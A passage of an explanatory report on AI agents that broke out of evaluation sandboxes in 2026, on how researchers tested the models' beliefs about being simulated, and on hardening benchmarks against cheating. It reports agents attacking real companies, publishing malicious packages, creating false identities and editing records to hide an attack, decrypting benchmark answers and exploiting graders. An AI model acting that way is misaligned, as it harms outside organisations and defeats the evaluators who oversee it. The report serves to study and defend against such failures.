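| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this run in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database of real data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran, and used a security company's stolen credentials | Wrote that it was in a simulation and continued |
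| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

The early Opus 4.6 run is from January 2026, and the earliest of the others is from April. None of the affected organisations that Anthropic could reach after its first search had noticed the activity.

In at least two of the four incidents, the agent turned to the internet after it had trouble reaching its intended target, much as o1 had searched for a target that never started. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to Claude's false belief that everything it could reach was part of the exercise, but in September it withdrew its strong claims about what Claude had believed.

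Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Many of the runs may have had no working connection or no obstacle that led the agent to look elsewhere, so this rate doesn't show that Claude rarely attacks real systems when it has the opportunity. The rate also leaves out agents that probed without breaking into anything. Anthropic later extended the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity, but this search also relied on a model to read the transcripts.

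*Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model made almost the same mistake as Opus 4.7, attacking a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. Irregular had built that test too, and a misconfiguration had again left it connected to the internet. Because the same faults in a test environment may have produced both cases, they are weak evidence that models from different companies share a tendency.

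### When the internet was open on purpose

AISI had two incidents of its own. The first was the security alert set off by an agent attempting an impossible task. According to AISI's account of cheating in evaluations, the agent had written and run code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI believes it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

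The second incident took place in July 2026, during a test in which AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on simulated computer networks. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused harm.

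In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to persuade one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Agents also left public messages and account details that later agents found and used, as had happened on the ExploitGym message board.

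A configuration error had led some agents to believe they could not solve the task without going outside its limits. But AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed. A task that seems impossible can therefore encourage an agent to go out of bounds, but it isn't necessary for this behaviour.

The case also raises doubts about a remedy that Anthropic proposed in July. Anthropic thought Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems it could attack. According to OpenAI's statement, AISI's prompt did identify the networks that agents were allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits. But it did not explain how agents could use the internet, so clearer instructions might still have helped.

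AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the activity began, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, it had turned off the filters that customers' versions of the models normally have. Anthropic later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. These cases therefore provide little evidence of how often customers' agents would behave this way.

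Agents have also gone beyond the test environment in tests unrelated to hacking. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of an internal evaluation in which a model had to find faster ways to train a small language model. OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the public benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got around the sandbox's restrictions to publish its work. It had already found a significant improvement, so it left the sandbox because the two instructions conflicted, not because the task was impossible.

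In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described further cases on live websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Claude had usually found a way around a restriction. Anthropic considered the effects minimal. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models got into real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

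Most of the cases that investigators have described in detail were discovered because an agent set off an alarm, or because a company searched its records after a competitor's disclosure. An agent that probed its surroundings, found nothing useful and returned to its task would probably not have set off an alarm, and a search for break-ins would have missed it.

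## What a model believes about its surroundings, and whether that explains its actions

A sorting function runs the same instructions whether a tester or a customer calls it. Volkswagen's software behaved differently in a test, but only in response to signals its engineers had chosen. An agent can form its own view of its situation from anything in its prompt. If it recognises a test, it may change its behaviour, which makes the result a poor guide to ordinary use. It may also mistake real systems for part of a test and attack them, as Claude did in some of Anthropic's incidents.

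"Belief" is a convenient word for a model's view of its surroundings, but researchers cannot observe that view directly. They can read what the model writes, question it, examine its internal activity, and watch what it does when they change the evidence. In the investigations of 2026, these methods often produced conflicting results.

### How Claude identified BrowseComp

BrowseComp is a benchmark that tests how well an agent can find obscure facts on the web. The Decoder describes how Claude Opus 4.6 began with ordinary searches, then grew suspicious of the question's unusual structure. It worked out which benchmark the question came from and looked for the answers. The benchmark's designers had encrypted them, but the key was in public code, so Claude wrote a program to decrypt them. When its web tool couldn't process the encrypted file, it found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted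 all 1,266 answers.

The search agents that Han and colleagues studied had also found benchmark answers on Hugging Face, but those answers were unencrypted. Encryption prevents that kind of retrieval, but it gave little protection here because Claude had identified the benchmark and could search for what it needed. A cleaner sandbox would not have helped, since the clue was in the question. Recognising the test gave Claude a way to avoid the work, whereas evaluators often worry that recognition will make a model behave unusually well.

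### Measuring evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to count the runs in which the model says, unprompted, that it might be in a test. A low count may only mean that the model recognizes tests without saying so. For example, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet both models could distinguish evaluations from real use.

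A classification test measures that ability more directly. Researchers show a model material from tests and from real use, and ask which is which. They need two rates:

P(answers "test" | test) and P(answers "test" | real use)

A model that always answered "test" would label 100% of tests and 100% of real tasks as tests, so only the gap between the two rates shows an ability to tell them apart. Even a large gap doesn't show that the model considers whether it is being tested while it works on a task.

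Researchers can also look for suspicion in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic used two tools for this in its investigation of the incidents. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of text, and the template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. The autoencoder's text can contain fabrications and the lens gives only single-word scores, so Anthropic looks for cases where the two agree.

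None of these methods gives a firm upper limit on how common evaluation awareness is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Suspecting an examiner and doubting the victims

Recognising a test can make a model more careful or less careful, depending on what it thinks the test is for. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's July incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. They let several models continue from a summary of the original run, while another AI system simulated the replies to their tool calls. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The researchers think this may be partly because it wrote more often that someone might be evaluating its alignment, meaning whether it behaves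 as its developers intend. Models that wrote this generally held back.

In Anthropic's replicas of the incidents, every run with a severely harmful action included reasoning that the systems or people involved were fake. A model that thinks its victims are imaginary has less reason to hold back, whereas suspecting that it is being tested gives it a reason to behave well. A single rate of evaluation awareness would combine these two suspicions.

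UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 in simulated cybersecurity tests. But Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replay of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Its attacks could reflect recklessness, a correct judgement that nobody would be hurt, or both.

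Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. Some models also describe real use as a simulation, so an agent that attacks whenever it thinks its surroundings are simulated will sometimes attack real people.

### How Anthropic tested its models' beliefs

Anthropic's July account of its incidents relied largely on what Claude had written in its reasoning. For its September assessment, Anthropic added experiments on three of the models involved. It showed individual tool outputs to separate copies of a model, without the rest of the run, and asked whether the outputs came from a real or a simulated system. It also cut transcripts short, inserted a question from a human and collected the model's answers. A general question such as "What's going on?" often drew a different answer from a specific one about the internet.

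In *resampling*, researchers return to a chosen point in a transcript, edit the evidence and let the model continue many times. This doesn't depend on the model's own account of its motives. If a false belief in a simulation caused a harmful action, evidence of a real system should make the action less common:

effect = P(action | signs of a real system) − P(action | signs of a simulation)

A strongly negative effect would support the false belief as an explanation, and an effect near zero would count against it.

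Resampling has its own weaknesses. The model resumes a transcript that already contains its earlier misbehaviour, which may encourage more of it. In longer continuations, a Claude model simulates the tool outputs, and in most experiments language models classify the results. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single rate.

### Mythos 5

In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the internet while writing that everything around it was simulated. Separate copies of the model judged 79% of the tool outputs from that run to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly read them that way in only about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the outputs as part of the simulation, and in the rest it didn't address whether the system was real.

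Some gap is unsurprising, because the copies were answering a direct question while the original was trying to solve a task. But the original also misread signs that it noticed. For example, when automated security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

Anthropic also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, around its 70th action, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and near zero when the package went online at around action 1,400. The model had become more confident that it was in a simulation while evidence against this accumulated.

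The resampling results are the strongest evidence against an honest mistake. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs of a real internet raised the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it took action outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%, whether Anthropic added signs of reality, added signs of a simulation or left the evidence unchanged.

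Stating outright that the host was on the public internet and was not an emulation worked better. With that one line added, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated place to upload it. A recent reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope also worked. The model stopped at once in 90% of continuations when the reminder was the last thing in its prompt, but in only 40% when three turns of its own work followed. Anthropic suspects that this tendency to continue what it was already doing contributed to the model's biased reading of evidence.

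Mythos 5 also gave inconsistent answers when questioned. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less, although it had learned nothing new. In similar exchanges, it claimed to be certain that the target was not real 56% of the time, and stopped or reduced its actions 7% of the time. It also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers that it thought operators would not read, compared with 13% of other answers.

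In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the autoencoder produced text indicating a real one. This makes the model's stated belief look unreliable, but it doesn't prove that the model was lying. Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence and found no sign of deliberate dishonesty in the model's reasoning.

Järviniemi and colleagues found the same mismatch between what the model said and what it did in the AISI incident. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of the model's earlier work, suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Once the summary included about four of these, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to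 attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. This finding depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, this pattern was clear in just three Claude models.

### The internal research model

After its intended target shut down, Anthropic's unreleased research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Separate copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence from this period pointed to the real internet, while the model itself had judged that 31% did. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. When Anthropic suggested that it had been biased, the model at least partly agreed every time.

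This model later recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. Anthropic's July account described this as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time, so the original decision looks lucky. The model might still have stopped later, if each further action gave it another chance to reconsider.

The model's belief about whether its surroundings were real made a large difference to its actions. It backed off in every replay where Anthropic began its reasoning with a sentence saying that the situation was real, and never when the sentence said that the internet was simulated. Even when the evidence that a system was real was unambiguous, the model didn't give up its task, but left the real targets alone and looked for simulated ones.

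This changed when Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. The model then gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. Zhong and colleagues had seen something similar when they let agents ask for human help with impossible programming tasks. The early version of Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident had tried to abort after accidentally cutting off its own target, but the command didn't work. The model tried seven more times during the run.

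### Opus 4.7

When asked during the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that it had reached a real company, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission. It generally assumed the company had some arrangement with the organisers, because its name matched the fictional target's and its site was reachable from the exercise network. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, a question the model had almost never raised itself, it always conceded that its actions were unauthorised.

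More evidence that the company was real made no difference, as expected, but signs that the attack was unauthorised had a large effect.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Went ahead without it | Went ahead with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs of a real internet | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the scope, as the latest message | 100% | 10% |
| Research model | A sentence in its reasoning saying the situation was real | 94.5% | 0% |
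| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site prohibiting access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |

Anthropic defined "going ahead" differently in each experiment, so the rows can't be compared with each other. For Opus 4.7, the definition includes even reading public pages, which made up much of the "going ahead" that remained after the notice on the site.

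### Repeating the incidents in a simulation

A few transcripts can't show how often a model would behave this way, so Anthropic built simulated versions. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag task was outside the permitted scope. Another AI model ran the environment and adapted it to bring out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Over 150 runs, the rate was 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

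In about three quarters of Mythos 5's harmful runs, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the others, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. It never wrote in a harmful run that both were real. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only when they wrote that their environment was simulated. They wrote this less often than Mythos 5, and when they did, they were less likely to do harm.

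The belief here was true, so this gives less support than it seems to for the view that a false belief leads to the harm. A model that noticed the simulation and attacked may have been reckless, or it may have judged correctly that there was nobody to hurt. Some of the messages from supposed humans were written by a language model and read that way. The rates may also be too high, because the simulator was looking for misbehaviour and nobody knows how often real tasks create these conditions.

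Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), which summarizes their parallel investigations, contrasts two explanations, better training and awareness of being evaluated. These are hard to tell apart using the replicas, because better training and better recognition of tests would both lower the rate of harm.

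Anthropic has some direct evidence about training. It made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one of them on deliberately impossible tasks, rewarding it only for accepting failure. The company released the other version, partly because employees found it more usable. In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy from midway through training and gave it a broader set of such exercises. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to remove the exercises.

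The problem also occurs outside hacking tasks. In simulated programming and data tasks that could not be finished inside the sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70%, so Mythos 5 was not the worst model on every measure.

### A fault in the test or in the model

In July, Anthropic put most of the blame on the test and considered the incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. It thought Claude's mistake was arguably reasonable, given the prompt and how realistic practice systems often look.

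In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar likewise treats the incidents as containment failures. He argues that familiar controls still determine the outcome, because the agents used the same methods as human attackers. He says evaluators should assume that an agent can reach the whole internet until they have shown otherwise. He also regards a model's ability to tell real targets from practice ones as a security property, so his position allows for better models as an additional defence.

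Claude's training lends some support to the idea of a reasonable mistake. Anthropic trains its models largely in simulations, so a model that concludes it is in one will usually be right. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 situations a model meets are simulated, and that it then sees evidence 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds still favour a simulation by about ten to one:

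999 ÷ 100 ≈ 10

Even at odds of ten to one, there is about a 9% chance that the targets are real. Few people would accept that risk of breaking into a stranger's company to finish an exercise. A model can therefore be reckless even if its estimate is sensible, and Mythos 5's own estimate of 5% did not justify continuing.

Anthropic's September assessment instead describes two faults in the models. They read evidence in a way that favours continuing, and they press on with a task despite possible harm. In July, Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, had made a stronger charge about OpenAI's agents, saying in AFP's *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) that they understood that OpenAI didn't want them to break out and hack another company, "but they did it anyway". The acknowledgements that METR found in the agents' reasoning support him considerably, but they are only what the agents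 wrote and weren't checked with a resampling test.

The experiments on Claude show that neither side's explanation is enough by itself. Anthropic acknowledges that isolation would have prevented its incidents whatever the models believed. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) likewise calls for test environments that prevent harm even when a model misbehaves. But a faulty environment doesn't determine what an agent does in it. When Anthropic placed other models at the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 never took the next step and Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5 itself.

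A false belief explains some models' actions better than others'. It explains much of what the research model did, though that model had reached the belief through biased reasoning. It explains less of what Mythos 5 did, since that model carried on when the evidence changed and stopped only when someone told it plainly. Opus 4.7 correctly believed that the company was real but wrongly assumed it had permission. Clearer instructions might have stopped it, but it had no good reason to assume permission without them.

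A model that behaves better in one situation may not behave better in another. At the point where the research model began attacking neighbouring systems, Opus 5 almost never held back. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also reports that Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 still sometimes reason in a biased way, though much less often than older models.

Nearly all of this evidence about Claude comes from its developer or from AISI, which ran one of the tests that went wrong. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes have since written *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but it assesses a separate document, the risk report,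 and relies only on that report. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the Claude incidents.

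## Designing tests for an agent that looks for other ways to pass

Evaluators usually can't retrain the model they are testing, but they can change the test. CAISI warns that no set of fixes suits every benchmark, because a restriction that blocks a shortcut may also block honest work. Test designers therefore have to weigh both effects for each restriction.

### Checking that the intended solution works

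Impossible tasks contributed to several of the 2026 incidents, and some were impossible only because of a mistake. After its July incident, AISI said it would add checks that each task is correctly specified and can be solved in the intended way.

The simplest check is to run a known solution in the same sandbox that the agents will use, because the problem may be with the machine rather than the task. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, did this for KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast programs for graphics processors. Some known solutions failed because the processor had too little memory.

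Other designers have an agent try the task. For the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of 120 professional tasks, a reviewing agent works through each task using the same interface as the agents under test. Two people then review the task independently. In a similar trial for *LifeVal*, OpenAI's benchmark of everyday errands (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026), a second model attributes each failure to the scoring criteria, the instructions, the environment or the first model.

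Discarding every task that an agent fails in a trial run can distort a benchmark. Zhong, Segal and colleagues exclude a task after four failures, which is reasonable when looking for loopholes. In a benchmark meant to measure the strongest models, the same rule would remove the hardest tasks, so a solution written by a person is a better check that a task can be solved.

### Stating the rules accurately

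When CAISI audited its logs, it found that its instructions had been unclear. It had never told agents not to look up flags or walkthroughs for Cybench, and its rules for CVE-Bench were too strict in one respect and too loose in another.

| Question | Old CVE-Bench instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| May the agent download the target's source code? | No, it may use only what the evaluator provides | Yes, and it may inspect the code |
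| May it look up analyses of the flaw or code that attacks it? | No | No |
| Must it use the flaw to cause the required effect? | Not stated | Yes, and any other method, such as overloading the server, counts as a failure |

CAISI relaxed the rule on source code because human security researchers often download it too. Under a stricter rule, the test would have measured how well agents work without a normal resource. The new wording also reduced false alarms in CAISI's transcript reviews.

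CAISI recommends that evaluators state every rule they intend to enforce, and no others, in a separate block that contains no hints. If evaluators state a rule but don't enforce it, models that ignore it gain an advantage over models that follow it.

The instructions also have to describe the environment correctly. In Anthropic's incidents, they wrongly described the sandbox as having no internet access. An evaluator could catch this mistake by trying to reach an outside address from the sandbox before each run.

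CAISI's new rule about using the specified flaw resembles ExploitGym's rule, which left agents with no permitted way to pass some tasks. Such a rule is safer when evaluators have confirmed that the intended attack works.

### Removing answers from the sandbox

Jain describes how Cursor replaces a repository's version history with a single entry before the agent starts and restores the original only for scoring. SWE-bench's maintainers now remove just the later history, which contains the fix, but the copies Cursor audited predate this change.

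Removing only the later history lets the agent still find out when and why someone wrote a piece of code, as a programmer normally could. Deleting the whole history is easier to verify. Either method would have helped with IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model that scored 81.4% on SWE-bench. moogician, a researcher who audits benchmarks under that name, reports that the model had copied answers from the history in 24.4% of its runs. Its corrected score was 76.2%.

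Designers also need to search configuration files, the output of earlier runs and the installed software for clues. Even an installed program newer than the fix can be a clue, as in Cursor's jq task.

### Separating the agent from the grader

SWE-bench Verified restores its test files before scoring, but *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this protection incomplete. The tests run in the same container as the agent's change, and the scoring system restores only the files on its list, so an agent could add a new file that changes how the testing tool reports its results.

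The Continual Learning Exam avoids this by grading in a separate environment, which can be on another machine. Each grading request starts a new container, and the scoring criteria and reference material never enter the agent's workspace.

ExploitBench gives the agent more freedom. Lee and Brumley let it read files throughout its container but write only to a workspace, so it can't change the grader. For many of its checks, the grader generates new secret values and runs the submitted attack three times, giving credit only if all three runs succeed, so the agent can't pass these checks by copying a value it saw earlier. The drawbacks are that each grading request starts the target program twelve times and that an attack that works only sometimes may get no credit.

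LifeVal has agents run errands on simulated websites, where they can still reach the simulation's internal interfaces. It adds a model as a second grader to check whether an agent used them. If so, the run scores zero, because real websites are unlikely to leave such interfaces open. This protects the score only when the second grader detects the exploit.

Thaman says protections like these are technically straightforward but rare in public benchmarks. The unprotected version of Thaman's own benchmark puts grading scripts next to the agent's files to mimic common practice.

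Separation can also deprive the agent of useful feedback. In ImpossibleBench, agents did worse on tasks that could be solved honestly when they could not see the tests. ExploitBench lets agents request grading as often as they like, but reports only which stages of the attack they have demonstrated.

### Adding hidden checks

An agent that can read a test can write code that passes only that test. CAISI therefore suggests adding hidden tests that use different values. For larger programs, designers can also hide tests of how the parts work together. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes SpecBench, where the visible tests cover individual features and the hidden ones combine them. A much higher score on the visible tests than on the hidden ones suggests that the agent did not build a program that works as a whole.

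Hidden tests still have to measure the right thing. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, required the agent to write a fast calculation in C. But moogician found that the tests checked only that the C functions existed and never called them, so an agent could do the calculation in Python and pass, even if the tests were hidden.

Extra checks can also reject correct work. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, underestimated agents' performance by 28 percentage points because part of its grader relied on outdated versions of websites. Designers can reduce this risk by running several different correct solutions through the grader. Zhong, Segal and colleagues checked their KernelBench changes against only one solution per task, and accidentally blocked a legitimate compilation method that those solutions didn't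 use.

### Deciding on internet access

Before deciding how to restrict internet access, CAISI looked at what its agents had used it for. The agents had mostly installed software packages. In cybersecurity tasks, they had also read documentation and used a public database of factored numbers for cryptography puzzles. CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline, while agents in cybersecurity evaluations can install packages and visit approved sites. AISI allowed open internet access in its July test but now requires evaluators to justify it.

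An agent that can reach only package services may still find the answer in a newer release of a library that contains the fix, as o3 did in CAISI's earlier tests. A designer can prevent this by supplying packages from a fixed date. ExploitBench already does so, mainly to keep its environments reproducible.

Evaluators also need to publish their choice. CAISI was running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it discovered the difference only by reading their transcripts. The benchmark's documentation had not specified a setting, so the scores were not strictly comparable.

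Cursor compared its standard set-up with a stricter one that removed the version history and blocked internet access except to approved package services. The table shows results for selected models, at their highest tested reasoning settings, on SWE-bench Multilingual, which contains bugs in several programming languages.

| Model | Standard set-up | Strict set-up | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
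| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

The strict set-up reduces Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 from 14.8 points to 6.0. Composer 2.5 is ahead of Opus 4.6 in the standard set-up but 4.5 points behind it in the strict one.

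This is a vendor's own study. It changed the history and the network together, so the table can't show how much each contributed. Some of the fall may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. But Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing, which suggests that most of the bugs can be fixed without that help.

### Letting the agent stop

An agent needs an acceptable way to end a run when it can't do the task. In several experiments, having one made agents less likely to exploit a faulty test or persist with an impossible task. An evaluator can add this option with a sentence in the prompt and a way to submit a report.

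The drawback is that an agent may give up on a task it could have solved. It may also lose points for being honest. LifeVal counts "Reported inability to find or verify information" as a failure, and Yang and colleagues say that such failures became more common with GPT-6 Astra, which they describe as OpenAI's most aligned model yet. If every task in a benchmark is solvable, this scoring is a fair measure of ability. But evaluators should record these reports separately from wrong answers, because a report may also reveal a fault that the earlier checks missed.

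### Attacking the benchmark before using it

Designers can look for remaining loopholes by trying to cheat on their own benchmark. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to do this in three stages. It first maps how the benchmark runs, where it stores its tasks and where the grader handles anything the agent can influence. It then searches for known kinds of flaw, with help from conventional code-scanning tools. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point to see the score. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during an ordinary run.

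Wang and colleagues derived eight classes of flaw from earlier incidents.

| Flaw class | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | SWE-bench Verified runs the agent's code and the tests in one container |
| Answers supplied with the test | NetArena, a benchmark of network management, publishes 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Running the agent's input as code | Part of AgentBench executes some answers instead of just reading them |
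| A judging model that the agent can instruct | WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, inserts the agent's answer directly into the judge's prompt |
| Weak text matching | Some WebArena tasks accept a long answer that happens to include the right word |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning work, does not treat an error during scoring as a failure |
| Trusting output the agent can alter | FrontierSWE, a programming benchmark, reads the score from a file in a folder the agent can write to |
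| Unnecessary permissions | AgentBench runs one of its containers with administrator rights |

BenchJack examined ten benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, MLE-bench, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld, WebArena, NetArena and AgentBench. It found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a task. AgentBench was the exception, because its tasks vary too much for one exploit to work on most of them. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to how much an agent could inflate its score.

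Another coding agent then repaired the benchmarks. The original exploits stopped working almost everywhere, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. In several of the others, the agent and grader still shared an environment, which a small code change could not fix. Repeated rounds of attack and repair on the four better-designed benchmarks reduced the share to below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

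These results don't show that models exploited the flaws. BenchJack is designed to find exploits, and it reads the benchmark's code, including the grader, before it starts. An ordinary agent sees only its task and sandbox, and would have to discover an exploit and choose to use it. Zhong, Segal and colleagues told three models to cheat but didn't show them the grader, and found exploits for 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, whereas BenchJack exploited nearly all of Terminal-Bench. CAISI's logs of agents working normally on SWE-bench Verified contained only a handful of unintended passes, although BenchJack could pass almost every task there too.

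A flaw that no model has used still matters, because a later model may find it. Zhong, Segal and colleagues address this with a loop of three agents. A hacker looks for an exploit, a fixer changes the grader to block it, and a solver checks that honest work still passes. They let the hacker read the grader to compensate for its being weaker than future models. When Gemini 3 Flash, a small model, served as both hacker and fixer, the loop reduced the success rate of attacks by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 76% to 0% on KernelBench and from 39% to 17% on Terminal-Bench.

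The repaired benchmarks are still not fully secure. When the researchers told Gemini 3.1 Pro about previously reported exploits, 39% of its attacks on Terminal-Bench still worked, down from 50%. People also need to check an audit's results, because an automatic fixer can make a task unfair without anyone noticing.

### Hardening a bug-repair task

The sorting function that drops repeated numbers shows how these measures work together. Suppose that in the first version of the task, an agent has the full repository, open internet access and the scoring tests, and its instructions are to make all the tests pass.

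The designer first applies the project's real fix in the sandbox and runs the tests, then runs them again on the original code. The first run should pass and the second should fail. These checks rule out an impossible task and a test that accepts anything. They don't limit the agent, but they make the task tidier than much real work, where nobody knows in advance whether a fix exists.

Next, the designer rewrites the instructions to require that the function return every number it receives, including repeats, and to forbid the agent from looking up a published fix. If a test contradicts the description, the agent should follow the description and report the conflict. This removes a reason to satisfy a faulty test, though real bug reports are rarely so precise.

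The designer then removes the version history after the date of the bug report, so the agent can't copy the fix from it. The test loses little realism, because a programmer working at that time would not have had the later entries either. The agent can still see when the bug first appeared.

Blocking the public internet prevents the agent from finding the fix on the project's website. A local package service with releases from before the fix lets the agent install what it needs without downloading a repaired version. Blocking the internet also removes the online documentation a programmer would normally have, so the designer might put a copy in the sandbox.

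The designer protects the grader by moving the scoring tests to another machine and leaving a few example tests for the agent to run. When the agent finishes, the system copies the agent's source code changes into a clean repository and scores them there. The agent can no longer read the scoring tests, edit them or leave behind a file that changes their results. However, a programmer sometimes has good reason to change the tests or the project's configuration, and this system would ignore those changes.

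An agent could still write a special case for 3, 1, 3, 2 if that list is in the example tests. The hidden tests therefore use new random lists, many with repeats, and check two conditions:

output[i] ≤ output[i + 1] for every position i that has a next number

count(v, output) = count(v, input) for every number v

The first condition checks the order, and the second checks that no number has been lost or duplicated, which rules out GenProg's empty list. These tests don't reduce realism as long as they check only what the description requires. If they also checked for a certain speed, they could reject a correct repair for missing a requirement the agent was never given.

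Finally, the designer adds a way for the agent to report that it can't finish, and has another agent try to pass the test without repairing the function. If that agent succeeds, the designer blocks the method it used, then reruns the test on the real fix and on a different correct fix.

The model may still pass by remembering the fix from its training data. The designer can't remove that memory, so they would have to write a new bug or use private code. Cursor prefers evaluations built from private repositories, partly because they let agents use their tools as they would in real work.

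### Measuring ability and propensity separately

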